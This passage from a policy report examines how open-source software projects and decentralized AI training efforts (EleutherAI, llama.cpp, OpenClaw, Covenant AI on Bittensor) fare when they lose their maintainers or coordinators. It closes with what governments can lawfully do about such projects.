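A fork can also lose its maintainers. Zhu and colleagues describe tokio-tar, a fork of a library for unpacking archive files. It became more widely used than related libraries before its maintainers effectively abandoned it. When researchers found a serious security flaw in these libraries, tokio-tar's users had to move to another fork to get a fix.

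### Counting the people a project depends on

The truck factor is the smallest number of developers whose loss would leave the rest of the team knowing less than half of a project's files. The name comes from imagining that those developers are hit by a truck. Suppose a project has ten files, of which Ana wrote four, Ben three, Cara two and Dev one, and each knows only the files they wrote. If Ana leaves, the others still know six files. If Ben leaves as well, the other two know only three, so the truck factor is two.

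Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, applied this rule to 133 popular GitHub projects. To decide who knows a file, they gave each developer a score:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer made to the file, and AC is the number everyone else made. Developers count as authors if they score at least 3.293 and more than 75 percent of the highest score for that file. Suppose Ana creates a file and changes it five times, and Ben changes it ten times. Ana scores about 4.44 and Ben about 4.36, so both count as authors. Ben would have to make 19 changes instead of ten before Ana stopped counting. This helps explain why some developers complained that the method gave too much credit to people who had moved on.

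About a third of the projects had a truck factor of one, and nearly a third had a factor of two. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57.

These numbers depend heavily on what researchers include. Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues counted the thousands of installation recipes that volunteers had contributed, and two when they left the recipes out. Researchers also have to recognize when two accounts belong to one person. According to *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026), missing such matches makes a project look safer than it is. If Ana had written two of her four files under a second email address and the analysis treated her as two people, the truck factor in the example would rise to three.

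Avelino and colleagues also asked developers whether losing these people would put their project in trouble. Developers at 30 of 62 projects agreed at least partly. Developers at another 27 disagreed, mostly because they expected somebody else to take over.

### How often somebody takes over

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined popular projects that had lost all their truck-factor developers. It counted a project as surviving if at least one new developer later learned enough of the code to join that group. This happened within a year in 64 percent of the surviving projects, and during the second year in another 23 percent.

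Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study with far more projects, many of them much less popular:

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all their main developers | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
| Survived | 128 (41% of those) | 8,849 (27% of those) |
| Recoveries that relied on one new developer | 86% | 96% |
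| Age of survivors compared with the rest | Younger | Older |

Popularity probably explains part of the difference, since a well-known project has more users who might step in. The definition of leaving also matters, because Avelino and colleagues counted developers as gone only if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent change. If a project's only developer left and nobody changed the code again, both dates would be the same, and the study would not record a loss. It therefore misses some projects that died immediately, so 41 percent looks too high.

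The 187 popular projects that failed this survival test still received a median of 126 changes after their main developers left, all from minor contributors. Some projects end for good reasons. *MALTA* (2026) cites a survey of developers who had archived their projects, in which the two most common reasons were that alternatives had overtaken the project and that it had evolved into a successor.

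The two studies' opposite results on age may both be right. Nourry and colleagues suggest that older projects have had time to attract users who might revive them. Avelino and colleagues suspect that some older projects are simply finished. Age may be a sign that somebody needs the software when a project is obscure, but nearly all popular projects already have users.

Neither study shows how much harm the departures did. Developers are more likely to leave a project that is already finished or that few people want, and such a project might have declined even if they had stayed.

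A recovery may not last. *Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) covers 750 scientific software projects that went quiet and then became active again. The most common outcome, at 32 percent, was a recovery followed by another decline. About 28 percent recovered for good, and 11.5 percent of the apparent revivals were only automated updates or a single burst of activity. The sample favored well-known projects, so these rates may not apply to obscure ones.

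Malviya Thakur and colleagues also show that the number of projects counted as abandoned depends heavily on the cutoff for inactivity. Of 18,030 scientific projects, all counted as abandoned after one month without activity, but only 8,010 did with a three-year cutoff. Price chose a cutoff too, counting a terrorist group as ended after two years without an attack.

AI coding tools may make activity an even less reliable sign of a project's health. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) warns that a few maintainers, or even one, can use AI agents to keep a project active while nobody else learns how it works. This problem might go unnoticed until a maintainer left.

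### When a fork divides the work

Robles and González-Barahona identified 220 forks that were significant enough for Wikipedia to mention. They reported outcomes for 218:

| Outcome | Forks |
|---|---|
| Both projects continued | 95 |
| Only the fork continued | 65 |
| Only the original continued | 30 |
| Neither continued | 19 |
| The projects merged again | 7 |
| Other | 2 |

In 44 of the 65 cases where only the fork continued, people had started the fork because the original project was ending or might end. The Apache web server began as a fork of an earlier server program after the institution behind that program stopped developing it. Robles and González-Barahona conclude that forking keeps software alive. But by their count, every fork started for this reason was still active, which is an implausibly high survival rate. Wikipedia probably leaves out most forks that failed in their first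 few months.

When the original project was not in danger, the fork stopped more often than the original did, in 30 of these cases compared with 21.

Even a successful fork can leave the original project weaker. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, studied three companies whose switch to more restrictive licenses led others to fork their software. In the year before the company behind the database Redis switched licenses, 12 regular outside contributors made 54 percent of the changes to Redis, and all of them stopped soon after the switch. Foster's figures imply that total changes fell from about 295 in an average half-year to about 208 in the six months after the switch, even though the company's staff made changes at nearly twice their earlier rate.

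Many of the outsiders moved to the fork, Valkey. Of its 29 regular contributors in the first six months, 18 had worked on Redis. Valkey published a stable version within three weeks. By contrast, nobody who contributed to OpenTofu, a fork of the infrastructure tool Terraform, had worked on the original. OpenTofu took more than four months to publish its first stable version, though it also had to build its own registry. These two cases suggest that a fork can start much faster if people who know the code join it.

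Developers working on separate forks also duplicate work and miss one another's fixes. Zhu and colleagues found that only 7 percent of the changes developers made in active forks were ever proposed to the original project, though most of these changes were probably of little use elsewhere. When the researchers screened half a million of them, they found 12,284 opportunities to apply a change to another project in the same family. Of 153 security-related cases they checked by hand, 83 potentially left a project open to a flaw that a related project had already fixed.

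Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers, split and reunited. By 2014, many contributors were unhappy with the company Joyent's control of the project and with the slow pace of releases. Several leading developers started a fork called io.js and published its first version in January 2015. Node.js released a new stable version the following month, its first in almost two years. Joyent agreed to hand the project to an independent foundation, and the two sides combined their work in Node.js 4.0 that September.

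The split lasted less than a year, and work sped up. After the merger, Node.js began releasing two major versions a year on a regular schedule. Both sides had a reason to reunite, since the fork had many of the most active developers and Joyent had the name that users knew.

### Projects that depended on one person

The library core-js lets websites use new JavaScript features in older browsers, and many of the world's largest sites rely on it. One Russian programmer wrote almost all of it. In 2020 he spent about ten months in prison after a fatal road accident. Existing copies kept working, but the library had no new feature release from December 2019 until November 2020, after he returned. He then resumed frequent releases.

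No fork replaced core-js while its maintainer was in prison. Users may have preferred to wait, because the existing version worked and his sentence had an end date. Large companies can therefore depend on a project that none of them is ready to maintain.

ReiserFS, a system for organizing files on a disk, lost its leader in October 2006, when police arrested Hans Reiser, who ran the company that developed it. A jury later convicted him of murdering his wife, and the company soon stopped operating. Other Linux developers could still repair the existing version, and it stayed in Linux until they removed it in version 6.13, released in January 2025. A former employee worked for many years on a successor, Reiser4, but it never became part of the main Linux kernel.

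ReiserFS was already in trouble before Hans Reiser's arrest, so the arrest doesn't explain all of its decline. Linux developers had objected to Reiser4 for years, and weeks before the arrest an engineer at SUSE, which had made ReiserFS its default file system, had proposed replacing it. Users could also switch to competing file systems. The arrest probably ended whatever chance Reiser4 had of catching up.

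### Sanctions and a lawsuit

In October 2024, a senior Linux developer removed about a dozen people with apparent Russian connections from the official list of maintainers. The project's leaders attributed the decision to legal requirements, and a later explanation cited American sanctions on certain employers. The removed maintainers mostly looked after drivers, the code that lets Linux work with particular devices.

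The next two versions of Linux came out in November 2024 and January 2025, each about nine weeks after the one before, which is the normal pace, so the project as a whole did not stall. The schedule doesn't show whether the drivers suffered, because Linux can come out on time even if nobody is carefully checking changes to an uncommon device. The truck factor of 57 doesn't show this either, because Avelino and colleagues left drivers out of the calculation.

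Yuzu was a program that let people play Nintendo Switch games on other devices. Nintendo sued Yuzu's developers in February 2024. Within about a week, they agreed to pay $2.4 million, shut the project down and stop working on such programs. Other people published forks within days. Nintendo then asked hosting sites to remove the forks, and GitHub took down more than 8,000 copies.

People copied Yuzu's code much faster than they rebuilt a development team. Several early forks made few improvements or closed, and developers were split among competing versions. Later forks, including Citron and Eden, were making substantial improvements in 2025, so steady development probably took about a year to recover. Yuzu's open-source license allowed people to copy its code, but the license was no defense against Nintendo's claim that the program illegally bypassed the protection on the company's games.

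### What predicts succession

No study has tested all the likely causes of a successful succession together, so the evidence for each comes mainly from surveys and individual cases. An open license is close to a requirement, because without one nobody else may legally publish a continuation. The license doesn't have to be permissive. Linux and Yuzu both used licenses that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code, which permissive licenses don't require.

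If several people have publishing rights, losing one of them doesn't delay the project while the others find a new name and persuade users to switch. Avelino and colleagues surveyed developers who had rescued popular projects, and 5 of the 27 who answered a question about barriers mentioned trouble getting access to the original project. Only lack of time was a more common answer.

Written knowledge probably helps too. Developers in the 2016 survey mentioned documentation 36 times as a protection against losing main authors, and an active community 15 times. Homebrew Cask lost its main author without serious trouble, which one of its developers credited to thorough documentation and colleagues willing to teach newcomers. These are opinions, not measured effects, but they fit Jordan's argument that bureaucratization helps militant groups replace their leaders.

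Companies that use a project can supply a successor and pay them. More than half of the rescuers who explained their motives said they used the software themselves, some of them at work. But paid developers can all leave around the same time when funding ends. The Point Cloud Library, which processes three-dimensional images, had six main developers, a high number for the projects in these studies. Five had stopped contributing by May 2014, and the last left in June 2015, around the time the nonprofit supporting the project became inactive.

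A foundation can hold a project's name, money and servers so that they don't leave with any one person. Foster found that forks drew contributors from more organizations than the original projects did, especially when a neutral foundation hosted them. Drawing on more organizations makes it less likely that one employer's decision will remove most of the developers. But a foundation has to obey the law where it operates, as the removal of the Russian maintainers showed. Volunteers scattered across several countries may be harder for any one government to reach.

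## What happens when a decentralized AI project loses its coordinators

Training an AI model takes processors and money as well as programmers, so copying the code may not be enough to keep an AI project going after its coordinators leave. Four loosely organized AI efforts have lost their coordinators since 2022. In each case the coordinators changed jobs or quarreled with their partners, and no government removed anyone.

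### EleutherAI, llama.cpp and OpenClaw

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord who wanted to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They could not afford the processors they needed, so companies let them use theirs. By February 2022 the group had published a model with 20 billion weights, one of the largest open language models at the time.

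By the end of that year, two of the founders had started Conjecture, an AI safety company, and a third had joined OpenAI. In early 2023, other members turned the group into a nonprofit research institute with paid staff. The institute later published a set of models for studying how language models learn and, in 2025, a large collection of openly licensed text.

EleutherAI stopped trying to match the size of the largest models, but the founders' departure may have had little to do with it. Training had become far more expensive, and companies such as Meta had begun to release open models, which made the original goal less pressing.

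The program llama.cpp runs language models on ordinary computers. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls that its creator, Georgi Gerganov, released it in March 2023 with a note that he had "hacked" it in an evening. On February 20, 2026, Gerganov and his team joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's announcement, *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026), said "not much" would change, because the team would still spend all its time on the project.

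This was more a change of employer than a loss of coordinators. Five weeks later, in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted, Gerganov was still explaining the problems of running models locally. He said that different groups develop the many components between a user's request and the model's answer, which makes the whole chain hard to fix. Even a coordinator who stays may have little control over the projects his own depends on.

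OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks for its user, was much younger. Its creator started it as a hobby and joined OpenAI in February 2026, barely a month after its release, according to MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*. The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the program would move to a foundation and remain open source with OpenAI's support. The creator said OpenAI had also promised to let him spend time on the program.

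The foundation would depend partly on the company that had just hired OpenClaw's creator. The announcements describe plans, so they don't show how well the program would do without either.

### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

The fourth case was a dispute involving a large training run. Bittensor is a decentralized network of AI projects tied to a cryptocurrency (Weiss, 2025, *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer, just halved*). Each project is called a subnet, and its contributors earn newly issued tokens. A company called Covenant AI ran Subnet 3, where it trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights.

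*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with at least eight high-end processors could join. In each round, participants trained their own copies of the model for about 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed records of the changes. A program scored these contributions and chose up to 20 to combine into the next version. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with about 17 in an average round. A few more were usually active than the program needed, so it could quickly replace anyone who dropped out.

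On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI announced it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of secretly keeping control of a network that was supposed to be decentralized, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people jointly approve upgrades to the network, but Dare said Steeves effectively controlled all three. He also accused Steeves of cutting off payments to Covenant AI's subnets and selling tokens to pressure the company.

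Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend the payments and that his sales amounted to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts in a chat channel. He did not respond to the claim about upgrades, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted after the exit that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's allegations.

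Subnet 3 had a new operator within days. Steeves rebuilt it under the name Teutonic and promised to train a model with a trillion weights, according to *Teutonic Is Live*, an enthusiastic article from TAO Daily, a site that covers Bittensor. But the model that came out in August has only 8.6 billion weights (dendriteholdings' documentation, *Teutonic-I 10B*), about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B.

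The participants also switched from training one model together to working separately, each trying to improve the best existing version. A new version replaced it only if it was measurably better at predicting the same samples of text. Between June 2 and August 10, participants made 2,163 attempts, and 203 succeeded.

The documentation reports averages of 62 percent for Teutonic-I and 58 percent for Covenant-72B on 11 tests. Nobody had independently reproduced these scores, and the documentation doesn't say whether the training data included any of the test questions. Even if the scores are accurate, they don't show that Subnet 3 could still organize a large joint run, because it hadn't attempted one.

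Covenant AI said that it would continue its work outside Bittensor. Other teams on the network were planning larger models, and one had just started training a model with 176 billion weights, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again*. But Steeves had promised a model with a trillion weights and the one that followed had 8.6 billion, which is a good reason to wait for results.

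The dispute also led to proposals for new rules. TAO Times' *From crisis to conviction* reported that Steeves presented a system in which a subnet owner could lock up tokens for a fixed period to show commitment. One participant objected that disgruntled contributors might use it to overthrow an owner. Another team offered to help subnets set up contracts that would stop a founder from acting alone, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*.

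Both proposals would replace some of the founders' authority with rules, which Jordan would expect to make the network more resilient. But they came after Covenant AI left, so they can't be the reason Subnet 3 restarted so quickly. A more likely reason is that the network's co-founder was still there and wanted it to continue.

### What coordinators supply

**Processors.** Covenant-72B's training could cope with losing any one of the participants who supplied processors, because others were waiting to join. An agreement with a single large supplier is harder to replace, especially if it rests on a personal relationship with the coordinator. EleutherAI relied on donated processors from the beginning and still found support after its founders left, perhaps because it had already published well-known models.

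A foundation can hold a project's money, but on Bittensor the value of that money depended on confidence. The network's token fell 15 percent within two hours of Covenant AI's announcement. Alliance News' *Astrid Intelligence positive despite Bittensor volatility* (2026) cites a company with an interest in the network as saying that the departing operator also sold a significant part of its holdings. Because Bittensor pays contributors in tokens, a lower price can reduce what they earn for lending processors, even on subnets not involved in the dispute.

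As in other open-source projects, passwords and publishing rights cause problems mainly when people part on bad terms or a coordinator dies without sharing them. Dare and Steeves fought over a permission as minor as deleting posts in a chat channel.

**Technical judgment.** Software could replace a missing participant in the Covenant-72B run, but the coordinators had to decide what to do when fewer people than expected took part. They had to lengthen the training schedule to process all the text they had planned to use. When progress later slowed, they found that making each combined update about a third smaller helped. Lidin and colleagues published both decisions, so a successor could learn from them but would still have to recognize the next problem, and few people have led a run like this.

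BTC-ECHO judged that Bittensor could replace a subnet more easily than it could recover lost trust. Participants in a joint run commit expensive hardware for months and need to believe that the coordinators will treat them fairly. A new coordinator can receive the passwords in an afternoon but may need much longer to earn the participants' trust. Earning it is probably easier for someone they already know, such as the members who took over EleutherAI.

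### Use, modification and joint training

Whether removing a project's coordinators would achieve a government's goal depends on what that goal is. The government might want to prevent people from using a model that is already public, slow further changes to it, or prevent the project from training a larger one.

Losing the coordinators hardly affects people's ability to use a public model. Covenant-72B has open weights, so anyone who had downloaded it before April 9 needed nothing from Covenant AI afterward. Programs such as llama.cpp may also let people use open models without an online service.

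Modifying a model takes skill, but it costs far less than training the original. Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then turned it into a chatbot with another 14.8 billion, or about 1.3 percent as many. A company or university could do similar work without the original team. The Teutonic participants made a long series of improvements with no common plan, although they needed an agreed test and somebody to run it. Losing its coordinators might therefore delay a project's next version while other people continue to publish their own.

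A joint training run depends much more on coordination, because the participants have to work on the same model at the same time with compatible settings. If the coordinators left halfway through and nobody could take over, the participants might be left with an unfinished model. None of the four cases shows what would happen then. Covenant AI had finished its model about a month before it left Bittensor. It had also published versions from earlier in the training, which a successor could have resumed from.

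Joint runs over the internet are still small compared with the training that large companies do. Researchers measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation is:

FLOP = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For Covenant-72B, this is 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³. The table compares it with figures for four other models. The INTELLECT-1 figure comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), and the other three come from Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Some of these are estimates, because companies don't always publish the numbers.

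| Model | Where training took place | FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² | One-eighth |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Data center | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 times |
| GPT-4 | Data center | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 44 times |
| GPT-5 | Data center | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | About 140 times |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used to train Covenant-72B falls within the range of those internet runs. On standard tests, it performed about as well as a Llama 2 model of similar size, which Meta released in July 2023.

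Epoch AI found that training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest runs overall had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in roughly five years. Epoch AI considers this unlikely before 2030, mainly because decentralized projects would struggle to gather enough processors. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supported a run about the size of GPT-4's in 100 days at its peak. A much larger project would have to persuade far more people to lend expensive hardware, which might make trusted coordinators more important.

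### Does the comparison with militant groups hold?

Open AI projects are neither violent nor secret, so Price's argument predicts that they will replace coordinators more easily than terrorist groups replace leaders.

The four cases fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence for it. All four projects were well known and could attract successors or employers. If a small volunteer project disappeared after its only organizer left, hardly anyone would notice. The coordinators also chose when to leave, and the llama.cpp team never stopped working on the project. A sudden death or arrest could do more damage, as the studies of startup founders suggest.

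A project might also lose the openness that makes succession easier. If a government made it a crime to coordinate an open training run, some people would move to private channels, use false names and keep fewer records. A successor would then find it harder to learn the work, and the remaining participants would find it harder to judge whether a newcomer was competent or honest. The project would become more like the groups Price studied, and the government would know less about it.

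Many other contributors would probably quit, because they have careers to protect and plenty of other things to work on. Militants in Pakistan became less effective partly because they were afraid to communicate. Fear of prosecution could similarly shrink an AI project even if it kept all its coordinators.

But the most cautious people might be the first to leave. If they were also the ones who insisted on testing models before release, the project could become both weaker and more reckless, as principal-agent theory predicts for militants who lose a restraining leader. None of the four projects faced a crackdown, so it is unknown which of these effects would be strongest.

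The factors that Jordan emphasizes may carry over better, since they don't depend on violence or secrecy. The companies and researchers who use an open project can supply money and new contributors, as the community around a militant group can. For example, Hugging Face hired the llama.cpp team. EleutherAI adopted a more formal structure after its founders left, and it continued to publish research.

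The effect of a project's age is harder to assess. OpenClaw found a large company to support it when it was about a month old, and llama.cpp did when it was almost three years old. Popularity may have mattered more than age here. Popular projects also find it easier to raise money and hire staff, so four cases can't show which advantage helps most.

### What governments can lawfully do

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the best-known proposal for AI deterrence, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will hold back from seeking AI dominance because their rivals could sabotage the attempt. They mention insiders who might tamper with a model or its training data, but most of the other attacks they discuss are on computer systems and data centers. Their theory would apply poorly to a project spread across many small sites, whoever coordinated it.

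Proposals for governing distributed training concentrate on hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that large data centers are an attractive point of control for governments because they are easy to detect and belong to a few organizations. Training over the internet could weaken that control. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory or size of unmonitored computing clusters and having internet providers or intelligence agencies search for hidden training.

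Rahman also recommends whistleblowing, which depends on people inside a project trusting the authorities enough to report something dangerous. Contributors are less likely to report it if the authorities treat developers as enemies.

AI developers are civilians, and organizing an open training run does not make them lawful targets. The disputed arguments about targeting scientists in weapons programs don't change that. Governments that want to influence these projects can offer developers jobs, pass regulations, ask courts for injunctions and prosecute actual crimes.

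Hiring a coordinator raises the fewest legal problems, because the coordinator can refuse, but it is a poor way to stop a project. The llama.cpp team continued its work at Hugging Face, and OpenClaw's creator expected to have time for his project at OpenAI. A government that hired a coordinator might be more likely to improve the project's safety testing than to end the project.

Regulation applies to whoever is in charge, so it doesn't depend on a particular person leaving. But many rules cover only very large training runs. Rahman gives thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP for safety evaluations under the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP for a California law, about 21 and 210 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Thresholds low enough to cover that model would also cover many university and company models that pose no special danger. Regulators may also struggle to decide who must comply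 if a project has no owner.

A court can issue an injunction ordering particular people to stop if it finds a legal basis, but others may still have copies and continue the work, as Nintendo's case against Yuzu showed. Prosecution is appropriate when, for example, someone steals computing time or knowingly helps with a cyberattack. Publishing research and organizing volunteers are generally legal, and prosecuting people for them under loosely related laws would frighten many developers who had done nothing wrong.

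Some of those developers do work that other researchers and governments rely on. EleutherAI's software for testing models is widely used, and Lidin and colleagues used it to evaluate Covenant-72B. Open models also let outside researchers look for flaws without a company's permission. Governments need developers to report those flaws and explain how new systems work. A crackdown on a project at the scale of Covenant-72B would risk that cooperation to delay a model less capable than others that anyone can already download.
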